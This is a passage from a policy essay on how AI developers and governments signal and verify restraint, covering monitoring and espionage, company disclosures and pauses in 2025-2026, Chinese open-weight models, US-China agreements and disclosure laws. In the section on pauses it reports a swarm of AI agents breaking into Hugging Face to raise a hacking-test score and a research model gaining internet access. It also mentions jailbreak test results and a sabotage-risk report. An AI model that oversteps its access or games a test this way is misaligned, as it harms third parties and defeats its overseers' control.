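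In joint research, a partner could plant a hidden weakness in shared equipment or learn how to evade it. Bucknall and colleagues still consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust could test evasion methods in secret and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

### False confidence and espionage

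Critics fear that weak checks would make governments too trusting. In the example above, a government that forgot about undeclared sites would be 85% confident after two clean results instead of 73%, and would hold back when it should not. Governments made a similar mistake about Iraq before 1991.

Inspectors should report what they did not examine and how often their methods fail, as well as what they found. Governments may still ignore these caveats if they have staked their reputations on an agreement. Opponents can treat any remaining doubt as proof that verification is impossible. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept and, as Daley points out, did not come from seismology.

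The espionage objection is harder to answer. Records of chip use could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites support military work and how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the records and learn more from them later with better AI. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival remains doubtful and demands more, and the demand increases the fear.

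Monitoring can expose less if it is designed to release only the answer to the agreed question and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory, used a simple version of this approach. The observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before a flight, or supply its own aircraft. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state.

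The risk of espionage therefore depends on the method. Satellites add little risk because states already use them, and tracking chip sales reveals less than monitoring how the chips are used. Continuous monitoring inside leading laboratories reveals the most and is the least ready. A verifiable data centre built for testing, like the one IFP recommends, need not contain secrets, so rivals could use one to test what monitors detect and leak before allowing them into working laboratories.

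## What AI developers and governments have disclosed, and how rivals reacted

Hostile states do not yet let each other put monitoring instruments in their data centres. In 2025 and 2026, AI rivals therefore learned about one another mainly from announcements, published tests, delays and rumours. Some disclosures were bare claims, while others included evidence that a rival could check or required the sender to give something up.

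A 2023 CSET study similarly classified AI policies using Quek's four kinds of cost. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, for example, or sink costs by building testing facilities. One of the study's cases was the release of language models. Anthropic had built its first Claude chatbot by 2022, but held it back until after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. The study treated the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid a race. But Anthropic did not explain the delay publicly until March 2023, too late to affect ChatGPT's launch. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the study criticised the company. He raised this with a co-author who was then on OpenAI's board.

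The table classifies developers' main disclosures since 2025. Here, an insincere developer is one that wants to look restrained but does not intend to hold back.

| Disclosure | Words, evidence or cost | What an insincere developer would lose by copying it | What rivals visibly did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (August 2025) | Evidence | Some embarrassment | Nothing known |
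| Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview (April 2026) | All three | Early sales of its best model, and some free computing | OpenAI offered wider access to a hacking model a week later |
| Calls to slow the industry down (July to September 2026) | Words | Almost nothing | Rival chief executives agreed within a day |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model (July to October 2026) | Cost | Weeks of training or sales | Anthropic delayed a model in November, giving other reasons |
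| Anthropic's delay of its next model (November 2026) | Words about a cost | Between a few days and six weeks of progress | No matching delay known by 5 December |

### Competitors test each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was selling. OpenAI (2025) found that two Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than OpenAI's o3 model. Anthropic found that o3 behaved best of the four OpenAI models it tested. The other three more readily helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

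A competitor's praise is more credible than a developer's own because the competitor gains nothing by it. But OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to be polite. Some tests also favoured the other company's model. In one, OpenAI replayed attacks its testers had developed against its own models, so Claude may have scored well partly because the attacks weren't designed for it.

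A rival could learn little about either company's restraint from these tests. Anyone could already buy access to the models, although the two companies relaxed some safeguards for each other. OpenAI had also launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out. Neither company is known to have changed its plans because of them.

Anthropic took a larger risk that October by publishing its own safety argument together with METR's independent review of it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. An insincere developer would have had to either convince METR or publish METR's objections.

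### A warning with evidence attached

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it would not put the model on general sale but would give access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their systems first.

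Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports, which are short codes computed from a text that don't reveal the text itself. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. The hashes also make selective disclosure harder, because readers can count the reports that are still missing.

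One of the partners was Google, which competes with Anthropic, so at least one rival could use the model and see what it could do. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested it. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

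The cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Free use costs a developer less than the price it would have charged, and some of the partners may become paying customers. Anthropic also gave up early sales to everyone else. But a developer without enough chips to serve the public would have lost little by restricting access, and an insincere one might have wanted the publicity. Ding notes that Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

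The restriction was also temporary. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals three levels of access, including a later Mythos model. A developer that only wanted to finish its safeguards before selling the model would have done the same, so the delay is better evidence of caution about one model than of willingness to slow down.

A Chinese official could have read the warning in the same announcement differently, as proof of a new American weapon. Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. CSET had cautioned in 2023 that a sender can send several signals at once, and that they may contradict each other.

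### Did the warning provoke OpenAI?

A week after the warning, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend a security programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer hacking-related requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach, and the software developer Willison (2026) called the new model OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos.

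The timing does not prove that the warning caused OpenAI's move. OpenAI had started the programme in February and made about five cybersecurity announcements between then and early May, roughly one every three weeks. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. If a response would have come within a week 90% of the time, and an unrelated announcement would have fallen in that week a third of the time, the observer should become only 73% sure that it was a response. Ding also concludes that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

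Anthropic's warning almost certainly did not cause OpenAI's next advance in ability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 to two weeks earlier, about 16 days after the warning, which is too short a time to plan, train and test a leading model from scratch. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the British network simulation in three of ten attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

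Anthropic's lead in this skill was therefore probably small when it gave the warning. Ding's model predicts that a rival may speed up its research after such a warning, but the only visible change at OpenAI was in who could use its models. If OpenAI also brought forward a training run, outsiders would not have seen it.

### A race started by a rumour

The clearest case of a developer reacting to news about a rival began with a rumour rather than an official disclosure. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had reportedly solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on all the open prize problems that day. It eventually assigned about 10,000 AI agents to one of them, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break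 down. The agents proved that the equations can, about 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI named the rumour as one cause. It also cited a new internal model that was performing much better than its predecessors, so the company might have tried the problems soon anyway.

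The rumour, which concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, was partly wrong. OpenAI approached them after finishing its proof, thinking they had solved the same problem, but learned that they had solved a related one about fluids without friction. OpenAI had raced against a result that did not yet exist, much as the United States had built missiles to close a gap that was in its own favour.

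The dispute that followed gives laboratories a reason to disclose less. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied seeing their work, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Researchers who suspect that a tool's maker might learn from their unpublished work have reason not to use the tool for it.

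A developer needs very little evidence to react when reacting costs little. Suppose the effort cost OpenAI $5 million and being first was worth $100 million to the company. It should then have started if it thought the effort had more than a 5% chance of making the difference. Working on a mathematics problem also carried no risk of catastrophe that might have held it back. Moving up the training of a new model would cost far more and might be dangerous, so a rumour would have less effect. The case shows how fast a developer can redirect its computing power, which matters when estimating a response window.

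### Words and pauses

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research, and described the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented.

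Such quick agreement is weak evidence of restraint. Each executive endorsed a slowdown that would also bind competitors, so a company that expected no such slowdown to happen could support it without giving anything up. When Anthropic raised the idea of an international pause, it said that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* doubted that the company wanted to slow down at all. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai stressed that the proposal depended on verification and on laboratories in several countries acting together, so Chinese readers could see that Anthropic was not promising to stop by itself.

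OpenAI's pauses set back its work. In July a swarm of about 700 of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to get a better score on a hacking test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

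Any developer whose agents had just escaped from a test would have reason to stop and repair its systems, whatever its intentions towards rivals, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI's admissions, like Anthropic's report of its broken filters, are much better evidence about safety than about restraint. Shelving a model is somewhat stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up sales it could have made. But an insincere developer could also claim to have withheld a disappointing model for safety, and would lose little if a successor was ready within weeks.

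Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A rival cannot plan around a pause if it learns about the pause afterwards and cannot predict when it will end.

### A delay that nobody forced

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better test of restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

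Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Six weeks is the delay to one large training run, while two to three days is the delay to dangerous capabilities. While the run waits, staff can keep running smaller experiments and improving existing models.

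How a rival should interpret the delay depends heavily on which estimate of the lost lead time is more accurate. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is restrained, and that a restrained developer would delay like this 60% of the time. If the delay really used up half a lead, perhaps only 20% of unrestrained developers would do the same, and the rival's confidence that Anthropic is restrained should rise to 75%. If it used up two or three days, perhaps 50% of them would, and the rival's confidence should rise only to 55%. With the 60% threshold from the earlier example, the rival would hold back under the first estimate but not the second.

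At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This would be harder for an insincere developer to copy than a late start, because the developer would lose those people's work for as long as they stayed away. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

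The wait is an instalment cost, since Anthropic bears it again with every new model. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The shorter wait is consistent with a company that would wait longer if its competitors did too, but an insincere company would also choose it.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Something else may have moved the price, but if restraint raises a company's value, companies have a reason to feign restraint. Competitors also cannot see when a company had planned to begin a training run, or whether it was ready in November. An evaluator working inside the company could confirm both.

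The delay may have done little to reassure China. In the same essay, Amodei rejected stopping AI development and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would resume development if the talks failed and China was determined to race.

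### What Chinese developers disclose

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. This is an unusually strong form of verifiable disclosure, because rivals can run any test they like on the models without asking. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

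CAISI is part of the US government, so a Chinese reader might suspect it of choosing unflattering tests. But the weights of the Chinese models it tested are public, so anyone can repeat the tests. Foreign governments cannot check American models this way when the developers keep the weights private.

Even when a company releases a model's weights, rivals still have to guess about any stronger models it has not released. The released weights can also mislead rivals about how well the company does research. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of secretly training their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, the Chinese models' scores partly reflect American progress, and an American official who used them to judge what Chinese companies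 can do independently would overestimate those companies.

Chinese developers have published less about safety. In its 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It added that the index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, where companies answer more to regulators. Chinese law requires developers to assess public chatbots and register them with the authorities, but foreign rivals do not see the assessments. A missing safety report is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result when the developer is Chinese than when it is an American company that published such reports for its earlier models.

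### An incident channel and a spoken accord

Governments have disclosed less than companies. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and both governments confirmed this in their own statements (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's development. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps meant to prevent misunderstandings.

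A state that planned to race could join such a channel without giving anything up, so joining is not evidence of restraint. The channel could still be useful in a crisis, when both sides want to avoid an unintended war. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the two countries to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. How well it works will depend on whether anyone answers. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The proposal also left out the companies, whose systems would probably be involved in an incident.

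Earlier disclosures could make messages sent through the channel more believable. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argued in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that a state which had already disclosed a fault in a military AI system would be more credible if it later blamed an incident on that fault. An insincere state could invent a fault and disclose it to prepare an excuse, but it would be advertising a weakness in its own weapons.

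The most useful reports may be the hardest to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, assessed the risks of government testing institutes sharing different kinds of information with their foreign counterparts. Agreed definitions of an AI incident carried little risk, but detailed reports of security incidents at AI companies carried a lot because they could show a thief how to steal a model. If sharing such reports is risky even among friendly governments, the United States and China will probably begin with definitions and brief notices.

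In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, China said only in its account that AI should always remain under human control, and neither side explained how the accord would work. In 2024, by contrast, the American account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi included a specific commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

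Without an agreed text, neither government can cite wording that the other has violated, so the accord barely constrains them. Satellites cannot show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. A state that intended to automate its weapons would therefore lose nothing by agreeing.

### How complete voluntary disclosure has been

Companies have kept their promises unevenly, as far as outsiders can tell. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised the US government. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company's security is poor, because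 it may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

Disclosure may also be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness about their models, compared with 58 in 2024, though changes in the criteria and in the companies scored could explain part of the fall. The scores ranged from 14 to 95, so a rival can infer more from one company's silence than from another's. These audits measure how much companies publish, so a company could score well by publishing false claims.

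### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes some of the choices that make voluntary disclosure hard to interpret. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons. This addresses the quiet rewriting that *Silent Revision* measured. They must also publish a report with each new leading model and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so developers now face a penalty for false claims that previously carried none.

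The law also covers models that companies use only internally. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. These summaries and reports go only to officials, so a foreign rival learns only that an American authority has received them. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

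The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set level of training compute, and the Commission must publish a list of these models. In Dye's theory of disclosure, silence about a result is more informative when others know the result exists. The list could have that effect, because rivals could see which models a company was legally required to test. But the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that internal testing falls outside the Act, The Next Web reported in October 2026.

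Penalties are much larger under EU law than under California's SB 53. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is never more than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a regulator had a 10% chance of discovering a false statement, the largest Californian fine would deter a company only if the statement was worth less than $100,000 to it. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest European fine would deter false statements worth up to €30 million. Neither sum is large compared with the value of winning an AI race, so a rival should expect these laws to improve routine reports more than they restrain a company that thinks it is about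 to win.
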